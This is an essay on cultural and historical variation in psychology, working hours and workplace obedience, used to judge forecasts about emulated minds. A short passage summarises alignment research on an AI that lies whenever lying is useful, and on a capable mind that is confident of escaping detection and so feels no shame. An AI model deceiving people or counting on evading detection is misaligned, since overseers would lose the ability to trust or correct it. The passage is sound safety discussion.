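A psychologist who tests only people from similar backgrounds may mistake their habits for psychological mechanisms that all humans share. Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010), in *The Weirdest People in the World?*, reported that 96% of the subjects in leading psychology journals came from Western industrialised countries, which have 12% of the world's population. They called such people WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) and gathered evidence that this group is often unusual.

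Some of this evidence comes from the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money with an anonymous second player, who can accept the offer or reject it and leave both with nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero. In industrialised societies, where most of the players were students, proposers typically offered 40 to 50%, and responders often rejected offers below about 30%. Many economists attributed this to an evolved human sense of fairness. Researchers then ran the game in 23 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers, and in some of the smallest, people made low offers and nobody rejected them. In almost half of the societies, people also became more willing to reject offers as the offers rose above an equal share. An American student who tried to predict how these responders would act by imagining himself in the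 game would probably be wrong.

Average offers were higher in societies where people bought and sold more and where more of them belonged to a world religion. Henrich and colleagues suggest that the game measures norms for dealing with money and strangers, which have developed since agriculture began. Some critics replied that people in different places may have understood the game differently. If so, the players may have shared more motives than the results suggest, but someone who expected the same behaviour everywhere would still have been wrong.

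Other differences relate more directly to work. In one experiment, European-American children worked longer on a task if they made some trivial choices about it themselves, while Asian-American children were just as motivated if someone they trusted made the choices for them. An analysis covering 17 societies found that people in Western societies go along with the group less than people elsewhere in experiments where the group gives an obviously wrong answer before the subject speaks.

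The best-known example in the paper has not held up as well. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make one look longer than the other. A comparison from the 1960s found that American students judged the lines equal only when one was about a fifth longer, whereas San foragers of the Kalahari showed no measurable illusion. The usual explanation was that people learn to see the illusion by growing up among the straight edges and corners of carpentered buildings. Amir and Firestone (2025) argue in *Is visual perception WEIRD?* that this is almost certainly false. Other animals are susceptible to the illusion, as are people born blind who later gain sight, and it also works with curves instead of straight lines. The older field data are inconsistent too. In 1905 the anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers reported a stronger illusion in two forest-dwelling groups in India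 than among the English. Culture may still affect other aspects of vision. Researchers have since reported such effects after comparing Namibian villagers with city dwellers in Britain and America.

Henrich and colleagues also list findings that recurred in every population compared, although few of the comparisons included many small-scale societies.

| Ability or tendency | What recurs | What varies |
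|---|---|---|
| Reading faces | People recognise basic emotions from facial expressions | Some expressions have local features, which have a smaller effect on recognition |
| Understanding false beliefs | Children come to understand that others can believe something untrue | The age at which they pass an explicit test, from 4 to at least 9 |
| Estimating quantities | People have an approximate sense of number | How far their language lets them count exactly |
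| Classifying living things | People sort plants and animals into groups within groups | Whether they would normally call a maple a "maple" or just a "tree" |
| Mixing people up | People confuse individuals who have the same kind of relationship to them | Which relationships cause the most confusion |

In each row, the same capacity appears but its timing or content differs, roughly as Tooby and Cosmides would predict. They distinguish innate psychology, which they think is universal, from the manifest psychology that develops from it in a particular environment. The ultimatum game measures manifest psychology, so its results are a poor basis for claims about humans in general. They might still apply to ems if developers scanned the sort of people psychologists test. A faithful copy of an American student would keep the student's expectations about fairness, at least at first.

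### Whether humans have a nature

Some philosophers of biology reject the idea of human nature. David Hull argued in 1986 that few traits are both universal within a species and unique to it, and that any such trait is a temporary accident of evolution. In his view, an animal is human because of its ancestry, so a person born without the capacity for language is still human. Hull also rejected defining a species by a cluster of typical traits, because biologists who look only at which traits occur together can divide organisms into species in indefinitely many ways.

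Machery (2008), in *A Plea for Human Nature*, accepts that these arguments defeat the "essentialist" notion of human nature as the set of traits that makes somebody human. He instead defends a "nomological" notion, which defines human nature as the set of traits that humans tend to have because of the evolution of their species. Walking on two legs qualifies even though some people cannot walk, and fear of sudden noises qualifies even though other animals feel it too. The belief that water is wet does not qualify, because people acquire it by touching water. Machery also excludes anything that evolution has made different in men and women, because he wants the term to pick out what most humans have in common.

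Other philosophers find this too narrow. Grant Ramsey's *Human Nature in a Post-essentialist World* (2013) proposes defining human nature by how traits cluster over human lives, which would make variation part of it.

Machery points out that his notion of human nature reverses Aristotle's. Aristotle held that people resemble one another because they have the same nature, while Machery uses "human nature" to sum up the many resemblances that evolution has produced. Such a summary cannot explain why a new case should fit it. We would expect an em to startle at a loud noise because developers had copied the brain circuits that make its original startle, whether or not anyone called the em human. If the original had a damaged amygdala, a part of the brain involved in fear, she might not startle, and her em might not either.

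### Minds that evolution did not build

An unedited emulation would have the brain that evolution and a human life had produced, so the evolutionary argument supports predictions about it even if nobody knows much about the original person. Editing weakens that support gradually. Tooby and Cosmides compare an organism to a car engine. A radical change to one part stops the engine unless the other parts change to match, but small improvements or defects do little harm. Hanson similarly expects that engineers could at first make only limited tweaks. An early tweak might make an emulation slower to get bored, but would probably not replace boredom with something else.

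In the longer run, two of the constraints that keep humans alike would not apply to ems. Engineers can change many parts at once so that they still work together, which random mutation almost never does. Yudkowsky noted in the comments under *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* that this is why the rule about complex adaptations does not hold for artefacts. The other constraint is sexual reproduction, which would scatter a set of fifty interdependent changes within a few generations, but a firm could copy an em with all fifty a million times.

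The evolutionary argument gives no reason to expect human drives in a mind that was not copied from a human. All humans can feel anger because they inherited the machinery for it, which a program written from scratch would not inherit. Yudkowsky complains about films in which an artificial intelligence stays calm and repressed until enough stress makes it angry, and its face then shows anger as a human's would. He thinks scriptwriters make this mistake because every intelligent being they have met was human. His example of something alien is natural selection, which has produced wings and immune systems without feeling or wanting anything.

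The next day he generalised the point in *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*. He argued that all human minds occupy a tiny region in the space of possible minds, and that two artificial minds might differ from each other more than either differs from us. If a trillion bits are enough to specify a mind, there are about two to the power of a trillion possible minds, and a single exception makes a claim about all of them false. He therefore advised against general statements about what artificial minds will do.

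This is a strong argument against saying that every intelligent being must feel pity or resent long hours. It is a much weaker guide to the minds people will build, because the number of possible designs does not determine how likely each one is. Engineers work from existing examples, keep what performs well and often want the result to suit human customers, so they do not choose designs at random. A forecaster needs to know something about how a mind will be built before expecting it to be unfamiliar.

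Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, considers one such method in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026). He imagines an artificial intelligence that learns much as the human brain does. Its developers would still have to write its reward function, the code that determines which outcomes it learns to seek. He thinks people are kind and honest partly because they have innate drives to see their friends happy and to win their approval. He expects that an AI that learned like a brain but lacked these drives would lie whenever lying was useful.

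Byrnes warns that adding the drives might not be enough, because they developed in human bodies and cultures and at human speed, and might produce different behaviour elsewhere. He writes that when he is tempted to lie, he pictures himself being caught and feels ashamed. A far more capable mind with the same drive might be so sure of escaping detection that it never pictured this. But shame might not depend on a risk of being caught, since some people care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character. For a long time, Byrnes kept changing his mind about how serious the problem is. A forecaster therefore cannot assume that two minds with the same drive will act alike in very different circumstances.

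Minds with separate origins can also come to resemble each other. One reader of Yudkowsky's post suggested that any system that searches for good solutions will need something like patience, or a sense of which ideas look promising. The Müller-Lyer illusion lends some support to the idea that separate minds can become alike. Amir and Firestone report that statistical regularities in natural scenes are enough to account for the illusion, so anything that learned to judge length from such scenes might make the same error. Astrid Zeman and colleagues reported in 2013 that a computer model of object recognition that they had trained to compare line lengths was also susceptible to it. But the model's design imitated part of the visual system, so its likeness to us was not wholly independent. Language models also resemble us because they learn from human writing.

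When two minds are similar because they do the same task, that similarity supports only predictions that depend on the task. A chess player can often predict a program's next move by asking what he would play, because a strong move is strong for either of them. But he would be wrong to expect the program to play worse in the fifth hour just because he would be tired by then.

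## How much working hours have varied

Everybody tires, but people in different societies and centuries have worked very different hours. Those differences are the best evidence on whether minds like ours would accept the twelve-hour days that Hanson forecasts for ems. They are easy to misread because some researchers count only paid jobs as work, and others count only the search for food. Total work means paid work plus unpaid work such as food preparation and childcare, and it can be more than twice either of the narrower figures for the same person.

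### Foragers and small-scale farmers

In 1966 the anthropologist Marshall Sahlins described hunter-gatherers as "the original affluent society". *The Original Affluent Society* defines an affluent society as one that easily satisfies its people's material wants, either by producing much or by desiring little. Sahlins thought that hunter-gatherers desired little and therefore needed to work only two to four hours a day. He believed people in market societies worked longer because markets kept creating new wants.

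Much of his evidence came from Richard Lee, an anthropologist who lived with the !Kung, or Ju/'hoansi, of the Kalahari. Hawkes (1985) cites Lee's 1968 figure of 12 to 19 hours of work a week in *How Much Is Enough*. Lee (2013) explains how he measured it in *The Dobe Ju/'hoansi*. For four weeks in July 1964, he checked at sunrise and sunset what each person in a camp of about thirty was doing that day. People spent an average of 2.4 days a week, or about 20 hours, getting food. His colleague Pat Draper found almost the same average, 2.3 days, at seven other camps in 1969.

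This count covers only the work of getting food to camp. The !Kung also spent about an hour a day each cracking nuts, and they butchered animals, cooked, fetched water and firewood, and made and mended their tools. Lee's fuller estimate is 42.3 hours a week, with 17.1 spent getting food, 6.3 on tools and 18.9 on housework. Men worked 44.5 hours and women 40.1. Lee does not list childcare, so the true totals were higher, probably by more for women than for men.

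Critics of the affluence thesis, including David Kaplan in *The Darker Side of the "Original Affluent Society"*, have objected to how its supporters counted work, which left out housework. But Lee points out that a forty-hour work week also excludes housework, and that North American employees with many children may do up to 40 hours of it a week. Comparing 17 hours of food-getting with a forty-hour job makes the foragers' advantage look much larger than it was.

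Bhui, Chudek and Henrich (2019), in *Work time and market integration in the original affluent society*, apply one definition of work to many societies, counting housework, childcare and preparing food as well as farming, foraging and paid jobs. Their records cover eight small-scale populations, including Efe foragers in Zaire, Kipsigis herders in Kenya and Madurese farmers in Indonesia. Between 1972 and 1987, anthropologists visited people there at random times and noted what each was doing, producing 45,019 observations of 863 adults. If someone was working during half of these visits, the researchers infer that they worked for half of the hours in which visits took place.

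Men who did no commercial work (work for wages or for sale) worked about 45 hours a week. Men who did only commercial work worked 10 to 15 hours more, depending on whether learning counted as commercial. Women worked about 53 hours whether or not their work was commercial. When Bhui and his co-authors added national time-use surveys from 14 industrial countries, men's hours still rose as work became more commercial, from about 45 to 55, while women's stayed close to 55.

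Sahlins was therefore partly right about markets, at least for men, but if cooking counts as work, he was wrong that foragers worked two to four hours a day. The Efe, who came closest to living entirely by foraging, worked the second-fewest hours of all the populations. Some of the other small-scale societies worked about as long as industrial ones.

Bhui and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot separate the possible causes. Because nobody assigned men to commercial work, the most energetic men may have sought it out, in which case moving other men into wage labour would add less than ten hours to their week. The anthropologists also made no visits at night, but they saw little sign of night work, and the uncounted work probably comes to no more than four hours a week.

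In *Engagement in agricultural work is associated with reduced leisure time*, Dyble, Thorley and colleagues avoid some of the problems of comparing societies by studying a single people, the Agta of the northern Philippines. The Agta forage, but many now also work on their neighbours' rice farms. The researchers recorded what everyone in ten camps was doing, four times a day during daylight. Adults were at leisure for about 35% of the time. In some camps all the work outside camp was foraging, while in others up to 80% of it was farm labour or other work such as collecting rattan to sell.

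Camps that did more of this other work had less leisure. The trend across the ten camps implies that adults in a camp at the 80% end would have about 15 percentage points less leisure than adults in a camp of pure foragers, or nearly two hours less in a twelve-hour day. Women accounted for most of the difference, and the trend for men was too weak to distinguish from chance. Dyble and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that the men could not work more without cutting into the rest they needed. But ten camps are a small sample, and they differed partly because some Agta were more interested in farm work than others.

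Farmers who grew all their own food also had long days. *Collections* (2025), a history blog's series on peasant life, describes a working day that ran from sunrise to sunset, averaging a little over twelve hours. The days were shortest in winter, when the fields needed the least work. Free peasants could also stop for a chat, which was harder for factory workers later, so peasants may have worked for much less than the full twelve hours.

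### England during the Industrial Revolution

Nobody surveyed how people spent their time in eighteenth-century England, so the economic historian Hans-Joachim Voth used the records of the Old Bailey, London's main criminal court. Witnesses often mentioned what they had been doing when they saw the crime or the suspect. Since crimes happened at all hours and in all seasons, their statements resemble a survey of what people were doing at random times. For *Time and Work in Eighteenth-Century London* (1998), Voth collected just over 2,000 observations from 7,650 cases dating from around 1760 and around 1800.

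In the 1750s, witnesses worked from about ten to seven in the morning to about ten to seven in the evening, on average. Fifty years later these times had barely changed, and Voth put the working day at eleven hours in both periods, excluding meals. The number of working days changed much more. In the 1750s, Londoners were far less likely to be at work on public and religious holidays and on Mondays, which many workers took off in a custom called Saint Monday. By 1800, neither Mondays nor holidays made a statistically significant difference to whether people were at work. If workers in the 1750s took off every Sunday, Monday and holiday, they worked 208 days, or 2,288 hours, a year. If workers in 1800 took off only Sundays and a week's worth of major festivals, they worked 306 days, or 3,366 hours.

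Some people worked on days off, especially farm workers. After allowing for this and for the shrinking share of workers in farming, Voth estimated that the working year grew by 585 to 738 hours.

Voth (2001), in *The Longest Years*, extended the study to northern England and to 1830, using a method that needs fewer assumptions. He calculated the share of witnesses who were at work, gave more weight to hours and days with few reports, and applied the result to people's waking hours. In 1760, 41.5% were doing paid work, which implies 2,576 hours a year, rising to 3,328 in 1800 and 3,356 in 1830. Over 52 weeks, these average about 50, 64 and 65 hours of paid work a week, mostly by men.

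Voth's 95% confidence interval for the increase between 1760 and 1830 is wide, from 138 to 1,422 hours, or about 4% to 55%. He is most confident that hours rose, less confident about how much, and least confident about the level in any one year.

Eric Sheng, who returned to the Old Bailey records to study women's work, thinks even this is too generous to the method. He objects, among other things, to Voth's list of 46 holidays, which came from government offices. Sixteen of them marked royal birthdays or the accession of George II. Few people would have kept those in 1800, and probably not everyone did in 1760. Sheng shows that if workers observed 36 of the holidays in 1760 and five in 1800, one of Voth's estimates of the increase would fall from 44% to 35%.

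His more serious objection is that crime records do not give a random sample of activities. Shopkeepers often appeared in court because someone had robbed them while they were serving, whereas a weaver at an indoor loom saw few crimes. When Sheng removed observations closely tied to a crime, his estimate of London women's paid work in the 1750s dropped from 3,070 hours a year to 2,298. Because the method can be off by a quarter, it is a poor guide to how many hours people worked, though it may still be a fair guide to change if the same biases were present throughout. On that assumption, women's paid hours rose by only 3% to 10% between the 1750s and 1830. Women in Sheng's records did not take Mondays off even in the 1750s.

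Sheng concludes that Voth's figure for the overall increase is too high but that nobody can say by how much. Other evidence suggests a smaller rise outside London. Gregory Clark and Ysbrand van der Werf compared the annual and daily pay of English farm labourers and inferred that they had worked around 300 days a year since the Middle Ages. Men in London probably worked substantially longer in 1800 than in 1760, but the evidence for England as a whole is much weaker.

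The reasons for the increase affect what it implies for ems. Jan de Vries argues that families worked more because they wanted the new goods in the shops. Voth also considered whether workers had more children to support. Herman Freudenberger and Gaylord Cummins thought that better-fed workers had more energy and so needed fewer days of rest. An em might well want things to buy, but it would not need food and would seldom have children. If the English had been taking Mondays off because they were underfed, their later increase in hours would be little evidence of how long ems would work.

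### The decline since the nineteenth century

The working year later shrank. British workers' annual hours fell by 717 between 1870 and 1938, according to the figures Voth used for comparison. This fall was about as large as the rise he found between 1760 and 1800, but it took nearly seventy years instead of forty. By 2015 the average worker in the United Kingdom worked 1,670 hours a year, half of Voth's estimate for 1830.

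Working hours still differ considerably between rich countries. In the same year the average was 1,757 hours in the United States, 1,738 in Japan and 1,354 in Germany. The average American worker worked about 400 hours more than the average German, or nearly eight hours a week. These averages include part-time workers, who are common in Germany, so the gap between full-time employees is smaller.

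In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that working hours would fall much further, to about fifteen a week within a hundred years. He expected living standards to rise four- to eightfold in that time, and thought people would still work mainly because they would feel restless without some work. *Revisiting Keynes' predictions about work and leisure* notes that material gains in some respects exceeded anything he could have imagined. But full-time employees in rich countries still work 35 to 42 hours a week, more than twice what he predicted.

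A rise in hourly pay affects hours in two opposing ways. People can afford more time off, but each hour off costs them more in lost earnings. Keynes gave most weight to the first effect because he thought people's basic needs were limited. He recognised that people also want to be better off than their neighbours, and that nothing fully satisfies this wish, but he underestimated how much it would keep them working. Employers also tend to offer full-time jobs or none, so a worker who would gladly take half the pay for half the hours often cannot. Many people also took part of their extra leisure as longer schooling and retirement, which figures for weekly hours do not include.

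Keynes correctly predicted that working hours would fall, but he was wrong about how far, even though he was forecasting for ordinary humans only a century ahead. Anyone who forecasts ems' working hours from their wages faces the same difficulty with a less familiar kind of worker.

### What the range shows about human flexibility

The main estimates are easier to compare side by side, as long as the reader keeps the middle column in view.

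| Population | What counts as work | Hours a week | Estimate from |
|---|---|---|---|
| !Kung adults, 1964 | Getting food | 17 | Lee |
| The same adults | Getting food, tools and housework, without childcare | 42 | Lee |
| Men with no commercial work | Total work | About 45 | Bhui and colleagues |
| Men with only commercial work | Total work | About 55 | Bhui and colleagues |
| Women, commercial or not | Total work | About 55 | Bhui and colleagues |
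| English workers, 1760 | Paid work, mostly men's | 50 | Voth |
| English workers, 1830 | Paid work, mostly men's | 65 | Voth |
| Full-time employees in rich countries today | Paid work | 35 to 42 | *Revisiting Keynes' predictions about work and leisure* |

The figures for total work range from about 45 to 55 hours a week. Paid hours in England and other rich countries have varied more, falling from about 65 to 40 or less, partly because of the growth of part-time work and holidays. The range across all the figures is almost fourfold, from 17 to 65 hours, but it mixes different definitions of work.

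Most of these differences probably come from people's circumstances. Only one or two generations separated the Londoners of 1800 from those of 1760, which is too little time for evolution to have made them more diligent, and no employer had bred or copied the hardest workers among them. But their prices, wages, customs and opportunities had changed. The estimates therefore show part of the human reaction norm for working hours. The comparisons over time are the best evidence for this, because people had some choice about whether to join the commercial workers or the other workers and, to a lesser extent, about which Agta camp to join.

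If the estimates are accurate, their range is a lower bound on how far circumstances can move human working hours, because people have lived in only some of the possible environments. An observer in London in 1760 might have thought that 50 hours of paid work was about as much as people would put up with, and would have been wrong within two generations. An em economy would put people under pressures that no human population has experienced, and their hours could move further than any in the table. But we can't tell from the range how much further, and measurement errors can make it look wider than it was. The highest of several uncertain estimates is likely to have been inflated by chance or bias, and Voth's figures for 1800 and 1830 may well be examples.

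Every figure in the table is also an average over a group, and individuals vary more than groups do. For men in the eight small-scale societies, Bhui and colleagues estimated a standard deviation of about 8 hours a week between the averages of different societies, and nearly 13 hours between men in the same society. Part of the variation within societies is noise, because the anthropologists observed the typical person only a few dozen times. If a man works 45 hours out of a 90-hour week of daylight and evenings, an estimate from fifty random visits will typically be off by about 6 hours. Without this error, the standard deviation within societies would be perhaps 10 or 11 hours, still more than the variation between societies.

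If men in a society work an average of 45 hours a week, and their hours follow a bell-shaped distribution with a standard deviation of 10, about one man in 44 works more than 65 hours. A forecaster who looked only at national averages would miss these men, though they might be exactly the workers an em firm would want to scan.

### Fatigue

Longer hours benefit an employer only if workers produce more. During the First World War, a British government committee recorded the hours and output of munitions workers, most of them women. The economist John Pencavel reanalysed the records in 2014 and found that output rose in proportion to hours up to about 49 hours a week. Beyond that, each extra hour added less, and those who worked 70 hours produced little more than those who worked 56.

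Long hours also harm health. An article from Indiana University reports that the effects appear above 40 hours a week, are strongest above 55, and are milder when the long hours last only a short time. Ems might avoid some of this damage because they would have no arteries to harden, but a faithful copy of a tired brain should make the same mistakes as the original.

Pencavel's result counts against the prediction that competition would push ems into very long hours. If the last 14 hours of a 70-hour week yield almost nothing, an employer who pays for the em's hardware during that time has a reason to cut those hours. Competition would then favour shorter weeks with more output per hour, unless ems tired more slowly than the munitions workers Pencavel studied.

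Ems might be able to work longer hours than the munitions workers Pencavel studied. Those workers stood at machines, travelled to the factory and often had a household to run afterwards. An em in a virtual office would have no commute or housework, and could spend all its time outside work on rest and leisure. Employers could also choose originals with unusual stamina or, more drastically, replace a tired em with a copy saved when it was fresh. Pencavel's figures therefore support the claim that fatigue limits useful work more strongly than they support a limit near 50 hours for ems.

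### Hanson's forecast for ems

The twelve-hour day that Hanson forecasts for ems is only about an hour longer than Voth's estimate for eighteenth-century London. The larger change would be the loss of days off. Twelve hours every day comes to 4,380 hours a year, nearly a third more than Voth's figure for 1830. If ems rested one day a week, they would work about 3,760 hours, which is within Voth's margin of error for 1830. The forecast is well above the average of any population in the table, though not wildly so, especially since those English workers also had unpaid chores that an em could skip.

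Hanson derives these hours mainly from low wages, which is consistent with hours falling as rich countries grew richer. But poverty alone does not produce long hours. The !Kung owned very little and worked about 42 hours a week, including housework. Lee attributes their way of life above all to sharing, which gave everyone in camp a portion of whatever came in. Without such an arrangement, an em that preferred a shorter day might lose its job to a copy of a rival. Hanson's forecast therefore depends at least as much on unrestrained competition as on low pay. Britain's working year shortened partly because unions and laws limited such competition, and an em society could limit it too.

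Hanson also relies on the choice of people to scan. In *Are Workaholics Human*, a post on his blog, he expects the first ems to come from people who are "both very productive, and willing to work very hard", and who rest for little longer than they need to recover. If so, the lives of individuals who already work that much are more informative than population averages. Hanson has known quite a few such people, many of them engineers, and judges their lives to be at least half as worth living as average ones, and often far more so. That judgment concerns their welfare and does not show how many hours they could keep up for years.

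Hanson looked for better evidence and found little academic work on people who work eighty hours a week or more. He therefore asked his blog's readers to describe anyone they knew who had done so for at least a year, counting commuting, study and childcare as work, and to say what such people gave up. For a clue, he also compared weekdays with weekends in a 2010 survey of how Americans spend their time. On weekdays they worked about three hours a day more than at weekends. They slept almost an hour less, watched about 40 minutes less television and spent half as much time socialising, but spent nearly as long on meals.

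The comparison may not apply to ems. Americans sleep less on weekdays partly because they can catch up on Saturday, which someone who works twelve hours every day cannot do. One reader who replied to Hanson worked more than eighty hours a week, but only if caring for a three-year-old daughter counted as work along with research and writing grant proposals. That reader planned to stop within a few months.

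## How much deference at work has varied

Hanson's ems would have to take orders as well as work long hours, and people can do one without the other. A weaver in his own cottage might have worked seventy hours a week with nobody telling him what to do. Deference means doing what a boss or other authority orders, whatever the motive. Docility is a lasting disposition to defer, rather than deference due to pay, fear or a lack of options. A copy of a docile worker should obey in most jobs, but a copy of someone who obeys for the money may stop obeying if the pay ends.

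In a 2016 post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson describes a long rise in deference. Foragers fiercely resisted anyone who tried to dominate them. Farmers accepted kings, generals and unequal wealth, but at work they mostly did familiar tasks without supervision. Industrial workers have bosses who give them new and often vague instructions, correct their mistakes and rank them against their colleagues. In another post on the blog, he says that most of our ancestors would be ashamed to see how servile we are at work. If he is right, humans have already moved a long way towards the obedience he expects of ems.

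### Foragers who refuse orders

The best-known evidence on foragers comes from the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who compared 48 small-scale societies. In *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy*, Boehm, Barclay and colleagues (1993) ask why the men in such societies live roughly as political equals, when the African great apes and most states have clear hierarchies. Boehm argues that followers deliberately dominate their leaders. If a man becomes bossy, the others criticise, mock or ignore him, and in extreme cases they kill him. One !Kung man told Richard Lee that "each of us is headman over himself", and a !Kung community might execute a man for extreme aggression.

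Most resistance was much milder. In the 1960s the anthropologist Jean Briggs lived with the Utku, an Inuit band of fewer than thirty people in the Canadian Arctic. A man called Inuttiaq led their church services and began telling the congregation when to stand. People complied at first, but more and more of them ignored him, and he gave up. Boehm assumes that they didn't much mind standing in church but worried about what Inuttiaq might order next.

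Inuttiaq could still give orders to his wife and his younger male relatives, and the band regarded this as none of its business. The equality Boehm describes held mainly between the heads of households. Boehm also thinks humans are as inclined to form hierarchies as other apes. On his account, foragers would have liked to dominate others but stayed equal because each could count on the rest to help put down anyone who tried.

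Stibbard-Hawkes and von Rueden (2025), in *Egalitarianism is not Equality*, likewise explain forager equality by self-interest, including people's wish to run their own lives. They think this equality lasts partly because people can move to another camp. Foragers' defiance is therefore a poor measure of how docile they were. Someone with allies and somewhere else to go can safely ignore an order that they might otherwise obey.

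### Farmers and their masters

Hanson's account of farmers fits people who worked their own land or made goods at home. The historian E. P. Thompson, in *Time, work-discipline and industrial capitalism*, says they worked by the task, not the clock. One weaver who also farmed kept a diary in 1782 and 1783. On a rainy day he might weave more than eight yards of cloth. On other days he stopped weaving to look after a cow that had just calved, pick cherries or attend a public hanging.

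Hired farm workers had much less freedom. Thompson thinks they were under intense discipline in the seventeenth century as well as the nineteenth. A farming manual of 1636 describes a ploughman who gets up before four in the morning and is still mending shoes or grinding malt at eight in the evening. Real ploughmen probably did less, and one farmer of the period complained that his men could loiter if they chose. But Stephen Duck, a farm labourer who became a poet, wrote of a master who counted the threshed bushels, accused his men of idling half the day and told them the neighbours threshed twice as much. Such a comparison is close to the ranking that Hanson considers modern.

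The historian Ann Kussmaul estimated that about 60% of English people aged 15 to 24 in the early modern period were servants, usually living in the master's household. Hanson accepts that children, servants and soldiers took specific orders, and that wives sometimes did. Together these groups made up most of the population, so his claim that our ancestors mostly escaped direct orders is true of men with their own land or trade but doubtful for nearly everyone else.

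### Clocks, fines and factories

The change was sharper in manufacturing. Gregory Clark's *Factory Discipline* (2003) describes workshops where people rented a machine by the week and came and went as they pleased. The owner of a lock workshop with 200 workers kept it open 16 hours a day and said that their hours were entirely their own affair. Factory owners instead fixed the hours and punished bad conduct. Between 1805 and 1813, one cotton mill fined its workers for dancing, for looking out of the window and, in one case, for "Terrifying S. Pearson with her ugly face". In the 1890s, 21 of 32 linen mills in Belfast locked out workers who arrived a few minutes late, even though the mills paid them only for what they produced.

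At least one employer imposed strict timekeeping some seventy years before the early cotton mills. Around 1700 the Crowley ironworks had a rule book of more than 100,000 words. It required thirteen and a half hours of work a day, not counting time spent smoking, singing, quarrelling or reading the news, and a warden kept the official clock locked so that nobody could change it. A witness from Dundee said that factory managers there changed the clocks themselves, putting them forward in the morning and back at night, and that workers were afraid to carry watches.

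Thompson thinks workers' attitudes eventually changed. The first generation of factory workers learned from their masters that time mattered, the second campaigned for a ten-hour day, and the third went on strike for overtime pay. By then they were arguing about the price of their time, no longer about whether an employer could buy it by the hour. Thompson admits that nobody can measure a worker's sense of time, so this is his interpretation of their demands.

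Some of the change may have come from habits people formed when young. Galbi (1994), in *Child Labor and the Division of Labor*, argues that early cotton mills hired mostly children because adults with no factory experience were relatively unproductive there. Mills later employed a larger share of adults, once enough of them had factory experience.

Some employers also failed to impose discipline. Josiah Wedgwood introduced the first recorded system of clocking in at his pottery, but his potters seem to have gone back to many of their old ways when he was no longer there to watch them. St John (2025), in *Work Effort and the Shoe Trade*, finds that British shoe manufacturers who moved production into factories from the 1870s had limited success getting more effort from workers, partly because they managed badly and partly because the union resisted.

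### Why workers accepted discipline

The usual explanation for factory discipline is coordination, since one missing worker could hold up all the others. Clark tested this against the idea that discipline made people work harder. In the early nineteenth century, factory workers earned about 17% more per unit of output than home and workshop workers using the same techniques, and about 60% more per week. They therefore produced about 37% more each week (1.6 / 1.17 ≈ 1.37).

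Coordination could not explain why factories paid so much extra for discipline. Clark imagined a weaving mill that let its workers choose their own hours, as long as each finished a fixed amount every week. The mill would have to open longer and keep larger stocks of half-finished cloth, but this would add only about 3% to the wage bill. In potteries, coordination mattered a great deal because a single pot could pass through 29 pairs of hands, yet potters kept their freedom into the twentieth century. Their equipment was cheap, whereas a cotton mill's machines were expensive, and an owner who got a third more cloth out of each one could afford to pay for discipline.

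Clark calls this the coercion theory, although he thinks that workers entered the factory voluntarily. He suggests that they wanted to earn more but could not make themselves work steadily. Each five-minute delay makes no visible difference to a week's pay, so a worker can lose a whole morning five minutes at a time, just as a dieter can break a diet one bite at a time. A locked gate prevents these small delays. Clark writes that workers "effectively hired capitalists to make them work harder", although they disliked the discipline.

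In an experiment published in 2015, the economists Supreet Kaur, Michael Kremer and Sendhil Mullainathan tested part of this idea with data-entry workers in Mysore, India. The workers normally earned a fixed rate for each correct entry. On some days they could instead choose a contract with a target, which paid the normal rate if they reached the target and half if they missed it. This contract could never pay more than the normal one, so a worker with perfect self-control had no reason to choose it. Workers chose it about a third of the time. Having the choice raised output by about 2% on average, and by more among workers who tended to speed up as payday approached. One of the experimenters linked the result to Clark's factories in a 2014 column, *workers effectively hired capitalists*, and compared an assembly line to a running partner who sets the pace.

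The experiment shows that some people will pay for discipline, but the effect was far smaller than Clark's third. The workers also chose their own targets and did not have to obey anybody, so their wish for help with self-control doesn't show that they were willing to take orders.

Karl Marx and the economist Stephen Marglin argued instead that factories allowed owners to take a larger share of what workers produced. Clark replies that workers could choose between employers. In 1838 the parish of Manchester alone had 182 cotton mills, and a mill that treated people badly without paying them more should have lost them to the others. But until 1875 a British worker who left before the end of a contract could go to prison, and Suresh Naidu and Noam Yuchtman found that employers prosecuted more workers when labour was in high demand. The threat of prison therefore kept some workers in their jobs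 when better ones were easiest to find.

Workers also had fewer alternatives as factories undercut home production. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson makes a similar argument about the United States. Adam Smith and Abraham Lincoln could hope that free markets would let most men work for themselves, but large firms later made this much harder. Anderson thinks that most employees now live under a kind of private government because they lose so much by leaving a job. The economist Tyler Cowen, in a reply to her, doubts that they lose as much as she says.

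Whichever explanation is right, the 60% higher weekly pay suggests that factory workers had not become docile. People who did not mind orders would not have needed so much extra money to accept them. Employers of Hanson's ems would pay too little to buy deference this way, so they would have to rely on ems that were docile or had nowhere else to go.

### The same workers in different mills

Comparisons between countries help separate people's dispositions from their surroundings. Clark (1987), in *Why Isn't the Whole World Developed?*, found that a New England cotton worker in 1910 did as much work as 1.5 British, 2.3 German, or nearly six Greek, Japanese, Indian or Chinese workers. The main difference was how many machines each worker tended.

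Mills around the world used very similar machines, many of them British, so equipment does not explain the gap. British managers ran 27 of the 55 mills in Bombay in 1895. Clark also considered experience, but even a generous allowance for it would have closed only 8% of the gap between China and New England. Visitors to Indian mills in the 1920s reported that workers could easily have looked after more machines but refused to. Some workers said they were content with their wages and that taking on more machines would be unfair to the many people who wanted work.

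Over a quarter of the workers in the northern American mills came from Poland, Portugal, Greece or Italy, where mills needed three to six times as many workers per machine. If these workers' attitude to work had been fixed, the American mills should also have needed extra workers. Selective emigration of the most energetic people does not seem to explain the difference, because Portuguese workers emigrated to Brazil too, and workers in the Brazilian mills were only about a third as productive as those in New England. Clark concludes that the cause lay in the local environment, though he could not say what it was.

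Managers may have mattered more than Clark allowed. In an experiment published in 2013, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues gave free management advice to randomly chosen textile plants near Mumbai, and productivity rose by 17% in the first year. That is still much less than the gap Clark found.

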